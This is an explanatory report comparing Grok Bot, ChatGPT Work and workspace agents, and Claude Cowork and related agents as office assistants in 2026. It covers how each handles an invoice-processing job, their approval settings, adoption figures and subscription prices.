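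The same reasoning explains why each Bot has its own memory. A legal Bot may need the history of a dispute, and a finance Bot may need years of accounts. If both histories went into one memory, the product would have more trouble finding what each job needs. The Bots share tools and skills because many of them need to browse the web or send email. According to the launch documentation, they also share a computer so that they can pass work to each other without setting everything up again.

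SpaceXAI also tried several ways of showing the computer, including a floating window and a full-screen view. The more prominent it was, the more users watched over the work. The designers made it less visible, with an icon that changes color while the computer is active, a side panel for anyone who wants to look, and a full-screen mode for taking over. They rejected dashboards and assignment boards for groups of Bots because these gave users more to coordinate.

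These choices save time when a Bot does the job correctly, but they also make some mistakes easier to miss. A person who reads only the Friday summary won't see that the Bot chose the wrong expense category. In SpaceXAI's user research, people who were shown one step of the work in an early design wanted to see the rest, mainly for reassurance that the Bot was on the right track. The final design offers that reassurance through a moving picture, which shows that the Bot is active but not whether its entries are correct.

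### What version 1.0 added

In August, each Bot worked for only one user. People could share a Bot's setup as a template, but the recipient got a separate copy without the original's logins or conversations. Team Bots, which let colleagues work with the same Bot, launched on September 28. According to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), team members share the Bot's files and skills. Each person can link connectors individually, or the team can set them up for everyone. Each person's conversation stays private, and the Bot keeps a separate memory for each user.

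With Grok Bot 1.0, users could share a Team Bot with chosen people or groups and work with it in Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). That post is dated November 2, but TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a Chinese report from November 12, puts the release in the early hours of the 12th, so some users may have received it later than the post suggests.

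The second change let Bots offer to take on work without being asked. This partly restated, in firmer terms, the launch post's claim that Bots were proactive. In the invoice example, the Bot might notice that a regular supplier hadn't sent their monthly bill and offer to write to them. SpaceXSI also said Bots had become faster and more reliable in the browser and better at writing documents and building presentations.

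For the invoice job, a Team Bot would let a bookkeeper and a manager use the same skill and see the same files. As of November, though, each person answered the approval cards for their own requests, so the manager couldn't use the Bot to approve the bookkeeper's payments. A company that wanted a second person to approve payments would have to arrange that in the accounting site or at its bank.

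## How did OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and workspace agents compare?

By August 2026 OpenAI sold most of what Grok Bot offered, but in separate products. Workspace agents ran in OpenAI's cloud, and teams could share them. ChatGPT Work was an agent for individuals that could operate websites and desktop programs, though it did much of that on the user's computer. Going by its announcements, OpenAI mainly lacked a lasting cloud computer on which an agent could stay signed in to ordinary websites while the user's laptop was shut.

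### From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI had tried something similar a year earlier. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 17, 2025) presented a version of ChatGPT that did tasks "using its own computer". A user could ask it to compare three competitors and make a slide deck, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. It navigated websites and asked the user to log in when a site required it.

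The early agents had trouble with long jobs. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) described an earlier test of Agent Mode in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, where tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. An agent with that limit can look up one supplier but will struggle to process a week of invoices. OpenAI has since marked the 2025 announcement as outdated, and it scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, two days before Grok Bot came out.

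OpenAI based both office products, workspace agents (April 2026) and ChatGPT Work (July 2026), on Codex, the coding agent it first released in April 2025. Codex can read files, run programs and check the results, which is as useful for reconciling a spreadsheet as for fixing a bug.

### Workspace agents

A workspace agent does a job for a team. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) calls these agents an evolution of GPTs, the company's earlier customized versions of ChatGPT. An employee describes a process, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools and test the agent. Colleagues can then find the agent in a shared directory and use it or copy it for another job.

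OpenAI's accounting team built a workspace agent for its month-end work. The agent prepares journal entries, reconciles balance sheets and explains differences from the budget. It also produces working papers with the source figures and control totals, which are sums a reviewer can compare with the original records. OpenAI said the agent finishes in minutes but gave no error rate.

Teams can also add an agent to Slack, where it picks up requests as they arrive. OpenAI's product team used one to answer employees' questions, link to the relevant documents and file a ticket when someone raised a new problem. At first a person had to mention the agent to get a reply. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), from May 28 the agent could also answer relevant follow-up messages in the same thread unless its creator turned that off.

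Workspace agents run in the cloud, so nobody has to keep a laptop open, and teams can schedule them. Each has a workspace for files, code and tools and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, a persistent memory. An agent's builder can require it to ask permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet.

OpenAI moved workspace agents from preview to general release on May 21. Grok Bot had no equivalent until Team Bots arrived on September 28, so OpenAI was about four months ahead in offering an agent that a whole department could share.

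Workspace agents, however, had a narrower reach than Bots. OpenAI listed connected apps, files and code among their tools, and teams could add their own MCP servers, but the launch post did not mention signing in to ordinary websites and clicking through them. OpenAI's customers could use ChatGPT Work for that.

### Cloud and desktop

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, alongside GPT-5.6, the model that ran it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), ChatGPT Work could work on a project for hours, splitting it into smaller steps and producing finished documents, spreadsheets and slides.

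ChatGPT Work ran in OpenAI's cloud on the web and on phones, where it could use connected services and, if administrators allowed it, a browser. In the desktop app for Mac and Windows, it could also use the files and programs on the user's computer. From July 16, cloud conversations synced across web, phone and desktop, but local ones stayed on the computer where they began.

Scheduled Tasks let the agent start without a new message. A task could run once, repeat at set times, respond to an event or watch for a change. OpenAI suggested using them to check several dashboards each morning and report what had changed, or to update a presentation whenever new feedback arrived by email. Scheduled Tasks therefore worked much like routines in Grok Bot.

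ChatGPT Work had three main ways to reach other software:

- **Plugins** are OpenAI's packages of connectors and instructions. They covered services such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and SharePoint. ChatGPT selected a suitable plugin from the user's request, or the user could name one.
- **The built-in browser**, in the desktop app, handled websites and online files. Users who preferred Chrome could install an extension instead.
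- **Computer Use**, also on the desktop, clicked and typed in the user's own programs and moved files between them.

ChatGPT's Computer Use worked in the background. *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, by firesidealpha, describes a launch demonstration in which ChatGPT had its own cursor on a Mac and reorganized the Apple Notes app. Working on the user's own computer suits a company that keeps its accounts in a program installed on an office PC. A Grok Bot worked on a cloud machine, which wouldn't have that program.

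Users decided what ChatGPT Work could access, when it should check in and which actions needed their approval. Some plugins asked for approval by default. The plugin for Apple's Messages app, which OpenAI added on August 20, showed the user the text and recipients before sending anything. In a second check called auto-review, OpenAI's models examined important actions before they happened, partly to prevent the agent from sharing sensitive information without permission.

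OpenAI's auto-review has almost the same name as Grok Bot's Auto Review, but the two may not cover the same actions. OpenAI's launch post described auto-review as checking actions that involve "connected tools and APIs", while SpaceXAI's November documentation for Auto Review also includes clicks. Someone using ChatGPT Work on a payment page would therefore have been wise to tell it to stop before clicking the final button.

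### The Friday invoices in ChatGPT Work

In August 2026, the small company could have used a Scheduled Task in ChatGPT Work to start its Friday invoice job and the Gmail plugin to find the week's invoices. These first steps were nearly the same as in Grok Bot.

The products differ at the third step, when the agent opens the accounting site, which has no API. A Bot uses the cloud browser, where the user has already signed in. ChatGPT Work would most likely have used a browser on the user's own computer. When OpenAI retired Atlas, it promised a better browser in ChatGPT with account login support "where available", and it directed people to the desktop app for deeper browser work. A cloud task may have been able to sign in to some sites, but the company could not have relied on that for its Friday work.

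OpenAI allowed Scheduled Tasks to include Computer Use. It didn't specify in its launch post whether the computer had to be on, but Computer Use can't operate a machine that is switched off. A locked screen was less of a problem, because since May Codex had been able to keep working on a Mac after it locked, in regions where OpenAI offered the feature.

Either product could therefore do the job if the bookkeeper is at her desk at 10 a.m. If she is on a train with her laptop closed, the Bot can enter the invoices, but ChatGPT Work has probably only collected them. ChatGPT Work could still prepare a spreadsheet of suppliers, amounts and due dates in the cloud, which she could upload later if the accounting site accepts imports. That would save much of the typing without giving the agent a login.

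At this step, the accounting site is also less likely to block an agent that runs on the user's computer, because the visit comes from the office network rather than a data center.

In the remaining steps, either agent can check for duplicates and hold the payments until the bookkeeper answers. She could also teach either one by example. OpenAI released Record & Replay for Codex on June 18, almost two months before Grok Bot appeared. The feature turned a demonstration on a Mac into a reusable skill, but it was not available at first in the European Union, the UK or Switzerland.

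### What OpenAI had, had in part, or lacked

| Feature | Grok Bot in August 2026 | OpenAI's products in August 2026 | Did OpenAI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | One lasting cloud computer per user, shared by all of that user's Bots | Cloud workspaces with files, code and tools, but no announced cloud desktop that kept a user's website logins | In part |
| Work while the user is away | Yes, including work in a browser | Yes with connected apps; steps on the user's computer probably needed it to be on | Yes, for most work |
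| Sign-in to sites without an API | In the cloud browser, where logins persist | On the user's computer; in the cloud only where supported | In part |
| Several agents together | Named Bots that message each other and share files | Parallel agents, and shared agents for teams, but no announced messaging between lasting agents | In part |

The gap in the first row is odd, because ChatGPT agent had its own computer in 2025. For its next products, OpenAI put more effort into connectors and the user's own desktop. That was reasonable for office work, because connectors were reliable and the desktop already had the user's files and logins. But the two halves of ChatGPT Work could do different things, so users had to know which half a job needed before leaving it unattended.

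Since April, OpenAI's workspace agents had been able to work while the user was away, although some coverage of Grok Bot's launch gave the impression that this was new. SpaceXAI extended unattended work to websites that no connector covers. That could matter a great deal to a company that depends on an old supplier portal, but it would make little difference to one that runs on Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

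OpenAI was stronger at running several agents than the table may suggest. The Codex app had managed parallel coding agents since February. According to firesidealpha, GPT-5.6 came with an Ultra mode that runs a team of agents at once. From July 23, desktop users could start tasks, ask about progress and coordinate several agents in one spoken conversation, which is close to what a chief of staff does in Grok Bot. But OpenAI had not announced a standing group of agents in which, for example, an invoice agent with its own memory asks a purchasing agent whether forty chairs have arrived.

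It isn't clear how many people wanted such a group. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that just over 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that a growing number of heavy users felt mentally "fried" from supervising several fast-moving agents. A chief of staff that collects the agents' results might relieve some of that strain, but users would still have to check the results.

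### Who used OpenAI's agents

Codex had more than five million weekly users by early June 2026, over six times as many as in February. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that about 20% of them were knowledge workers rather than software developers, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. So roughly a million people were using a coding agent for reports, spreadsheets, contracts and similar work before ChatGPT Work existed.

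It was still a small part of OpenAI's audience. At the end of September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Five million is less than 0.5% of that, although the two figures are almost four months apart.

Johnston and colleagues, a team of OpenAI economists and outside academics, compared three groups of people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days ending around June 11. The last column counts only the tokens the models wrote.

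| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and Enterprise accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The columns differ so much because an agent writes plans, commands and drafts as it works, which adds up to far more text than a chatbot produces. A few heavy users can therefore account for a large share of the text. The first column better indicates how many people had changed the way they work.

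The individual accounts in the first row include free ones, and the researchers did not publish a separate figure for paying subscribers. The gap between OpenAI's staff and its subscribers was probably smaller than the gap between "almost all" and "under 1%", but how much smaller is unknown.

Through August 2025, the average OpenAI employee used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Engineers had moved most of their use to Codex by December. Legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026 and switched much faster.

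Customers may have lagged behind for several reasons. *From Asking to Doing*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, concluded that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organization supports it. One of the researchers teaches at Wharton and did the work as a paid contractor for OpenAI. The explanation fits the difference between businesses and individuals, but the data can't distinguish it from simpler explanations. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and have colleagues who share tips. Many people with free accounts have no office work to hand over.

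An office agent can do little until someone connects it to the company's email, files and records, and most users at typical firms evidently weren't using such connections yet. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of OpenAI's employees used plugins each week, compared with 21% of active users at the heaviest-using tenth of customer firms and 9% at typical firms. SpaceXAI would face the same obstacle with Grok Bot, perhaps to a lesser degree because a Bot can sign in through a browser.

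Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all these figures come from OpenAI. The adoption figures also predate ChatGPT Work. They show that agents had spread well beyond programmers by the summer, but not how many people used OpenAI's new office agent when Grok Bot arrived.

### Changes up to December 2026

OpenAI filled most of the gaps within months. On September 3 it launched GPT-6 Astra and promoted the model's ability to use a computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). On September 29 it introduced Dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). When a Dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, with read-only access to the user's apps. One tester's Dot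 found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval to send it. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compared Dots to Grok Bot and OpenClaw. OpenAI had yet to let users control several Dots at once (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*), but it was already previewing specialist agents for employers and had tested some on invoice processing. On December 2 it extended Dots to the Plus and Business Standard plans and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). By then, Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager, and users could stop or redirect background work in a new activity view (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI was still planning to give Dots their own email addresses, which Bots already had in November.

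## How did Anthropic's Claude Cowork and related agents compare?

Claude Cowork was almost seven months old when Grok Bot came out. By then it could keep working in the cloud after a user closed their laptop, if the job needed only connected services and files already online. It needed the user's own computer to work with a website that had no connector, much as ChatGPT Work did. Anthropic also sold Claude Tag, a shared agent for Slack, and Claude Managed Agents, a service developers could use to build their own cloud agents.

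### From the laptop to the cloud

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for Claude Max subscribers with a Mac. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it brought the abilities of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to other kinds of knowledge work. Pro subscribers got it on January 16, and it became generally available on macOS and Windows on April 9.

The early version of Cowork ran on the user's computer. In such sessions, the agent's loop runs directly on the machine, and any code that Claude writes runs in a virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the system. Cowork therefore had easy access to local folders, but it stopped working when the laptop went to sleep. Users had to keep the app open, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). Scheduled tasks, added in February, also required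 the computer to be awake. In March, Dispatch let people send jobs from a phone in one continuous conversation, but the desktop still did the work and had to stay on, as Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains.

On July 7, Anthropic began letting Cowork sessions run on its servers, and users could start or check them from the web or a phone. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of preparing for a client on Monday at 6 a.m. With no device online, Claude reads the email threads, call transcripts and recent news, writes a briefing, and drafts a follow-up email without sending it. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude sends an alert if it needs permission to continue.

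Anthropic therefore had an always-on office agent five weeks before SpaceXAI did, but the cloud version was a beta that went to Max subscribers first and to other plans over several weeks. Some customers may still have had only the desktop version on August 11.

A cloud session also ends sooner than a Grok Bot computer does. Cowork saves the files it delivers to the user but doesn't keep its other working files after the session, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Cloud tasks couldn't use Claude's memory of ordinary chats until August 25, two weeks after Grok Bot's launch. Users could still run a task on their own computer, but they couldn't move it to the cloud once it had started.

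Cowork's customers already used it for the kind of work Grok Bot was meant to do. By Anthropic's count, more than 90% of use was outside software development, and business operations and content creation together made up about half. The 90% figure is not comparable with the 20% of Codex users who were knowledge workers, because Anthropic's customers who write software have Claude Code and little reason to use Cowork.

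### Files, websites and programs

Cowork tries the most precise tool first. Anthropic gives the order as connectors, then a browser, then the screen.

Claude can read and change local files only in folders the user has connected, and a cloud session reaches those folders through the Claude desktop app. If the app is closed, the session continues without access to them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*.

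In August, Claude usually worked on websites through Claude in Chrome, an extension that runs in the user's own browser and uses the accounts already signed in there. Anthropic's post that month, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, recommended the extension for internal dashboards, old systems and vendor portals that have no connector. In one of its examples, which is close to the invoice job, Claude opens several vendor portals in separate tabs, reads the amounts and dates on the invoices, and builds a budget spreadsheet. The extension could also learn a workflow from a recording, a feature Anthropic added in December 2025, six months before OpenAI's Record & Replay.

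Cowork got its own browser at the end of August, as eWeek reported on August 31 in *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026). The browser has none of the user's logins unless the user copies them over or signs in again. It runs inside the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, so closing the laptop still interrupts the web part of a job.

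The last resort is computer use, which Anthropic introduced on March 23 for Pro and Max subscribers. Claude asks permission before using each program. Like OpenAI's version, the feature can operate software installed on an office PC, but only while the PC is awake and the desktop app is open.

### Sub-agents, schedules and permission

In Cowork, Claude draws up a plan, breaks the work into subtasks where needed, and may run several sub-agents at the same time, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Each sub-agent is another run of the agent loop, with its own instructions and share of the material. Given sixty contracts, Claude might start six sub-agents, have each read ten and return the renewal dates, and then merge the dates into one table. This saves time, and no single agent has to take in all sixty contracts at once.

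A scheduled task in Cowork is a saved prompt. The user sets how often it runs, and each run opens a new session. As of November, Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* listed hourly, daily, weekday, weekly and on-demand runs. It did not list event triggers, such as the incoming emails that can start a routine in Grok Bot. A task tied to a local folder runs only while the computer with that folder is awake.

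How often Cowork stops to ask depends on a setting. As of November there were three modes:

- **Manual** pauses for approval before Claude acts, except with connector tools that the user has marked as always allowed.
- **Auto** lets Claude continue while an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those that look unsafe.
- **Skip** lets almost everything through with no check. Anthropic used to call it "Act without asking", which was franker.

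Cowork also asks before it permanently deletes a file. In its July announcement, Anthropic promised that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." That can't be true for users who have turned approvals off, and it is only partly true in Auto, where software usually does the reviewing.

### Claude Tag and Managed Agents

Claude Tag is closer than Cowork to a persistent agent. Anthropic launched it on June 23 as a beta for its Team and Enterprise plans. Everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude, so when one person tags it with a request, anyone else can follow the work or take over the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), it remembers relevant information from the channel and can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. It also follows up on threads that have gone quiet, if administrators allow this. Two days after Grok Bot's launch,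 Anthropic let Claude Tag consider the wider conversation, instead of one message at a time, when deciding whether to join in (Anthropic, *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, 2026).

Administrators can give a private channel its own tools and memory. A legal channel's Claude can then have access that the engineering channel's Claude lacks, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*. This separation is stricter than Grok Bot's, where each Bot has its own memory but all of a user's Bots share files and logins. Anthropic was also selling its shared agent three months before SpaceXAI introduced Team Bots.

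However, Claude Tag worked only in Slack. Its launch post describes connecting it to tools, data and codebases but doesn't mention signing in to ordinary websites through a browser. With the right records connected, it could tell a finance channel which invoices were overdue, but there is no sign that it could enter them on an accounting website.

Claude Managed Agents is for developers. It launched on April 8, according to the Italian edition of the announcement, Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026). A developer defines an agent's tasks, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs it in the cloud, supplying the agent loop, an isolated place to execute code, and a record of each step. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* says sessions can run for hours and keep their progress if the connection drops. Agents could also start and direct other agents, but at launch developers had to request access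 to this feature.

Asana, which makes project management software, used the service to improve agents that take on tasks inside customers' projects. The Japanese company Rakuten built specialist agents for sales, marketing and finance, and said each took less than a week to deploy. A company with developers could have built something like a group of Bots on Anthropic's service in August, but the bookkeeper in the invoice example could not have built one from the Claude app.

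### The Friday invoices in Cowork

The first two steps, starting on schedule and finding the invoices in Gmail, would work much the same in Cowork as in Grok Bot. The user should tell Claude to deliver the PDFs as finished files, because Cowork might not keep them otherwise after the session ends. A Bot would keep its copies in the shared workspace.

Cowork differs from Grok Bot mainly at step three, when the agent has to open the accounting site. ChatGPT Work also differs from Grok Bot at this step. In August, Cowork would have used Claude in Chrome on the bookkeeper's computer. If she was at her desk and already signed in to the site, this was simpler than Grok Bot because she wouldn't have had to log in again on a cloud machine. If her laptop was shut, the job stopped there, because a browser can't run on a sleeping computer. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether the desktop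 app must also be open for Claude in Chrome to work.

Like ChatGPT Work, Cowork could still have prepared a spreadsheet of the invoices without her. She could then have reopened the session at her desk and asked Claude to enter them.

Anthropic is more cautious than SpaceXAI about step six, the payment. Claude in Chrome asks before a purchase, so it could have held each payment for the bookkeeper's approval. But Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, which dates from after the August comparison, strongly advises against using either browser to take actions with financial accounts. Anthropic gives a similar warning about computer use. Collecting invoices from a vendor portal is one of its examples of what the browser can do, but paying them is plainly what it warns against. Entering them in the accounts is a less clear case. SpaceXAI also tells users to keep approvals on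 for payments, but it presents invoice processing as ordinary work for a Bot.

If the accounting site had a connector, the whole job up to the payment could run in Anthropic's cloud, and the bookkeeper would notice little difference between the two products.

### Which of the four features Anthropic had

| Feature | Anthropic's products in August 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own computer | A temporary cloud environment for each Cowork session, without a lasting desktop or website logins | Partly offered |
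| Work while the user is away | Yes, with connectors and online files; browser and screen work needed the user's computer | Already offered, for most work |
| Sign-in to sites without an API | In Chrome on the user's computer, with the user's existing logins | Partly offered |
| Several agents together | Sub-agents within one job, and separate Claude Tag identities for teams, but no standing group for one user | Partly offered |

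The first and third rows both reflect Cowork's lack of a cloud browser that stayed signed in. OpenAI began to close a similar gap in its own product during the summer. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* noted that OpenAI had just given ChatGPT Work a cloud-based browser when Anthropic added a browser to its desktop app. At the end of August, Anthropic was the furthest of the three companies from letting an office agent use websites while the user's laptop was shut.

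As with ChatGPT Work, this mattered mainly to companies that depend on websites without connectors. Cowork could already read email, search shared drives, write reports and build spreadsheets overnight.

### Sub-agents and named Bots

The agents in the fourth row differ in how long they last, though both companies could truthfully advertise several agents working in parallel. Cowork creates a sub-agent for one part of one job, and the sub-agent's work ends when it returns its result to the main agent. A Bot remains after the job is done and keeps its memory and routines.

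Suppose one supplier's invoices always show the total before tax. A sub-agent might work this out on Friday and enter the right figure, but the following Friday a new sub-agent starts without that information unless someone has saved it in the task's instructions or in a file. The Invoices Bot can keep it in memory, and the user can also correct the Bot once and expect the correction to carry over. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reported that its agents checked documents 30% faster because they remembered common problems from earlier sessions. Anthropic chose that testimonial, but the mechanism is plausible for any repetitive office job.

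Persistence also has drawbacks. A Bot's memory can go out of date, and someone has to decide which Bot does what, notice when two overlap, and delete those that no longer have a purpose. Sub-agents need no maintenance. The user asks for a result and may never learn how many agents worked on it.

A standing team also matters less when the company keeps good records. In Grok Bot, the Invoices agent might ask the Purchasing agent whether the forty chairs have arrived. In Cowork, Claude could check the delivery log itself or send a sub-agent to do it. The Purchasing agent has an advantage only if it knows something that nobody wrote down, such as the user's instruction to reject ten damaged chairs.

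The choice depends on how much of the job repeats each week. For a single large project, such as reviewing sixty contracts, sub-agents are enough and leave nothing to manage afterward. For a weekly duty with many small exceptions, a named Bot should need less explanation over time. Cowork users could get some of this benefit from saved instructions and skills, but they had to update those themselves.

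### Changes up to December 2026

In October, Anthropic began offering some customers an agent with a cloud browser, which it had previously lacked. It had started merging Cowork into ordinary Claude conversations on September 16, and from October 6 all new Cowork tasks on individual plans ran in the cloud. On October 21 it opened a preview of Claude Duet, a separate app, to a waitlist of Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, according to *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026). Duet has its own virtual machine with a browser, so it can use websites while the user's devices are off. It sends a morning brief, checks connected apps every few hours, and shows the user what it plans to do before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes anything. *Claude Duet Is Anthropic's Answer to Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI Dots* (Quintet, 2026) compared it directly with SpaceXSI's product. Duet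 keeps its history in a single thread instead of dividing work among named agents, and at launch it couldn't show users its browser, according to *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026). On November 25 Anthropic extended the preview to India, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan, and in India it offered Team customers a public beta and Enterprise customers a private one, according to *Anthropic Brings Its Always-On AI Agent Claude Duet to India* (Faisal, 2026).

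## What did the three companies charge?

On August 11, 2026, Grok Bot was the most expensive of the three to start using. One person needed a $200 monthly plan and a company paid $120 a seat, while Claude Cowork came with a plan that has usually cost $20. By August 26, a $20 Cursor subscription included Grok Bot, so buyers had more reason to ask how much work each subscription covered before the agent stopped or cost extra.

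### Prices on launch day

SpaceXAI sold Grok Bot only as part of three subscriptions. *Grok Bot pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026) lists Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and Cursor Teams Premium at $120 a seat. Its publisher, eesel, sells customer-support agents priced by the ticket, so it has a commercial interest in the article's warnings about Grok Bot's running costs. But the article quotes SpaceXAI's documentation from launch week, and Constellation Research also gives the $120 figure.

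The team plan cost less per person than the individual plan, Ultra, even though it included everything in Ultra plus central billing and single sign-on. The third subscription, SuperGrok Heavy, cost more than either. One Heavy subscriber complained on launch day that the app was prompting him to pay another $250 a month, or "$550 monthly for both", so he was evidently already paying about $300. The app shouldn't have prompted him to pay extra, and Kharisma blamed launch-day faults.

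The launch post left out two cheaper ways to use Grok Bot. Individuals could claim a one-time free trial. People with a $40 Cursor Teams Standard seat, which included no Grok Bot allowance, could also use the trial or pay by usage. Paying by usage suited a light test, but with daily use it could easily have cost more than the $120 seat.

ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both went on sale at $20 a month in 2023 and still cost that in early 2026. ChatGPT Business and a standard seat on Claude's Team plan have recently cost about $25 to $30 a month without an annual commitment. These figures are approximate because OpenAI or Anthropic could have changed its prices by August.

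The $20 Claude Pro plan included Cowork on the desktop, but Anthropic gave the cloud version first to subscribers of Max, which has started at $100. On August 11, someone who wanted Cowork to keep running with the laptop shut may therefore have needed Max. For that person, the fairer comparison was $100 for Max against $200 for Grok Bot. ChatGPT Plus, also $20, is the obvious plan to compare for ChatGPT Work, although a cheaper plan may have included the agent too. Workspace agents required ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or one of the plans for schools.

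### From $200 to $20

Many Cursor customers were annoyed to find their plans excluded. "Fine. I will cancel my subscription," one wrote under Cursor's announcement on Reddit. Ten days after launch, SpaceXAI extended Grok Bot to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and all Cursor Teams plans (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026). Tech Dev Notes, a site that records changes to technology companies' web pages, reported in *xAI Docs* (2026) that Standard seats now had a weekly allowance.

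A second expansion followed on August 26. That day, Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) recorded that Grok Bot's product page listed Cursor Pro at $20 and SuperGrok at $30. The table's SuperGrok Plus price comes from LLM Reference's September 2 page on Grok Bot (2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | When it first included a Grok Bot allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Pro | $20 | August 26 |
| SuperGrok | $30 | August 26 |
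| Cursor Teams Standard | $40 a seat | August 21 |
| Cursor Pro+ | $60 | August 21 |
| SuperGrok Plus | $100 | August 21 |
| Cursor Teams Premium | $120 a seat | August 11 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | August 11 |
| SuperGrok Heavy | About $300 | August 11 |

Grok Bot's lowest price for one person had fallen by 90%, to about the same as Claude Pro or ChatGPT Plus. It included a cloud browser, which the rival products lacked or had only in part. Cheaper plans had smaller allowances, so a $20 subscriber got the same product as an Ultra subscriber but could do less work with it.

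People who wanted only Grok Bot could get it for less through Cursor. According to the October 25 edition of Cursor's *Plans and billing*, Cursor Pro, Pro+ and Ultra gave the same level of Grok Bot use as SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus and SuperGrok Heavy, respectively. At the August and September prices, the Cursor plans were $10, $40 and about $100 cheaper. The SuperGrok plans made sense for people who also wanted the Grok chatbot and its image and video tools. Buying both gave no extra Grok Bot use, because Grok Bot used only the larger allowance.

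### When the allowance runs out

Grok Bot's allowance resets every week. In August, SpaceXAI did not publish its size in tokens or dollars. When a subscriber used it up, Grok Bot could continue on what Cursor calls on-demand usage, priced by model and number of tokens. According to the launch-week documentation, there was "no Grok Bot-specific spend cap yet". By late October, subscribers could set a monthly limit on on-demand usage, but a Bot that was already working could exceed it to finish its job. If on-demand usage was turned off, Grok Bot stopped when the allowance ran out and stayed off until the weekly reset.

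On individual Cursor plans, the weekly Grok Bot allowance was separate from the one for coding. In the Cursor forum thread *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a Pro subscriber asked about $69.94 of Grok Bot use and was told that none of it had come out of the $20 monthly credit for coding models. Once the weekly allowance ran out, any further Grok Bot use went into the same on-demand bill as the rest of Cursor. On Pro+, this extra use first consumed any referral or promotional credit on the account, according to a reply in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*.

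One user reported in *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* that paid use had begun without prominent notice after the meter reached 100%. On launch day, another customer's app showed 48% of the allowance gone while the Cursor dashboard showed no use. Companies faced a greater risk of unexpected charges because, as of October, Cursor enabled on-demand usage by default on its Teams plans.

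OpenAI's workspace agents were free until May 6, 2026, after which OpenAI charged for them in credits. OpenAI did not say in its April announcement how many credits a typical job would take. In ChatGPT Enterprise, a company's employees share one pool of credits. Administrators can set a weekly limit per person and a higher one for heavy users, according to OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*. Per-person limits protect the pool from one runaway agent better than a single company-wide cap would.

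Claude's personal plans have used time-based limits instead of credits. In early 2026, one limit reset every five hours and another reset weekly, and a subscriber who reached either could wait or pay for extra use at API prices. Claude Tag's work in Slack channels counts against the organization's balance rather than anyone's seat, and administrators can cap the monthly total, according to Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*.

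At all three companies, scheduled tasks use the customer's budget whether or not anyone reads the results. Anthropic's *Managing spend*, a lesson for Enterprise customers, warns that a forgotten Cowork task keeps drawing on the customer's pool and that administrators have no dedicated control to prevent it. Anthropic recommends that employees review their scheduled tasks and delete any they no longer need.

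### A month for a team of five

| Plan | Price per seat | Five seats | What could cost extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Teams Premium, August 11 | $120 | $600 | Grok Bot use beyond the weekly allowance |
| Cursor Teams Standard, August 11 | $40 | $200 | All Grok Bot use after the free trial |
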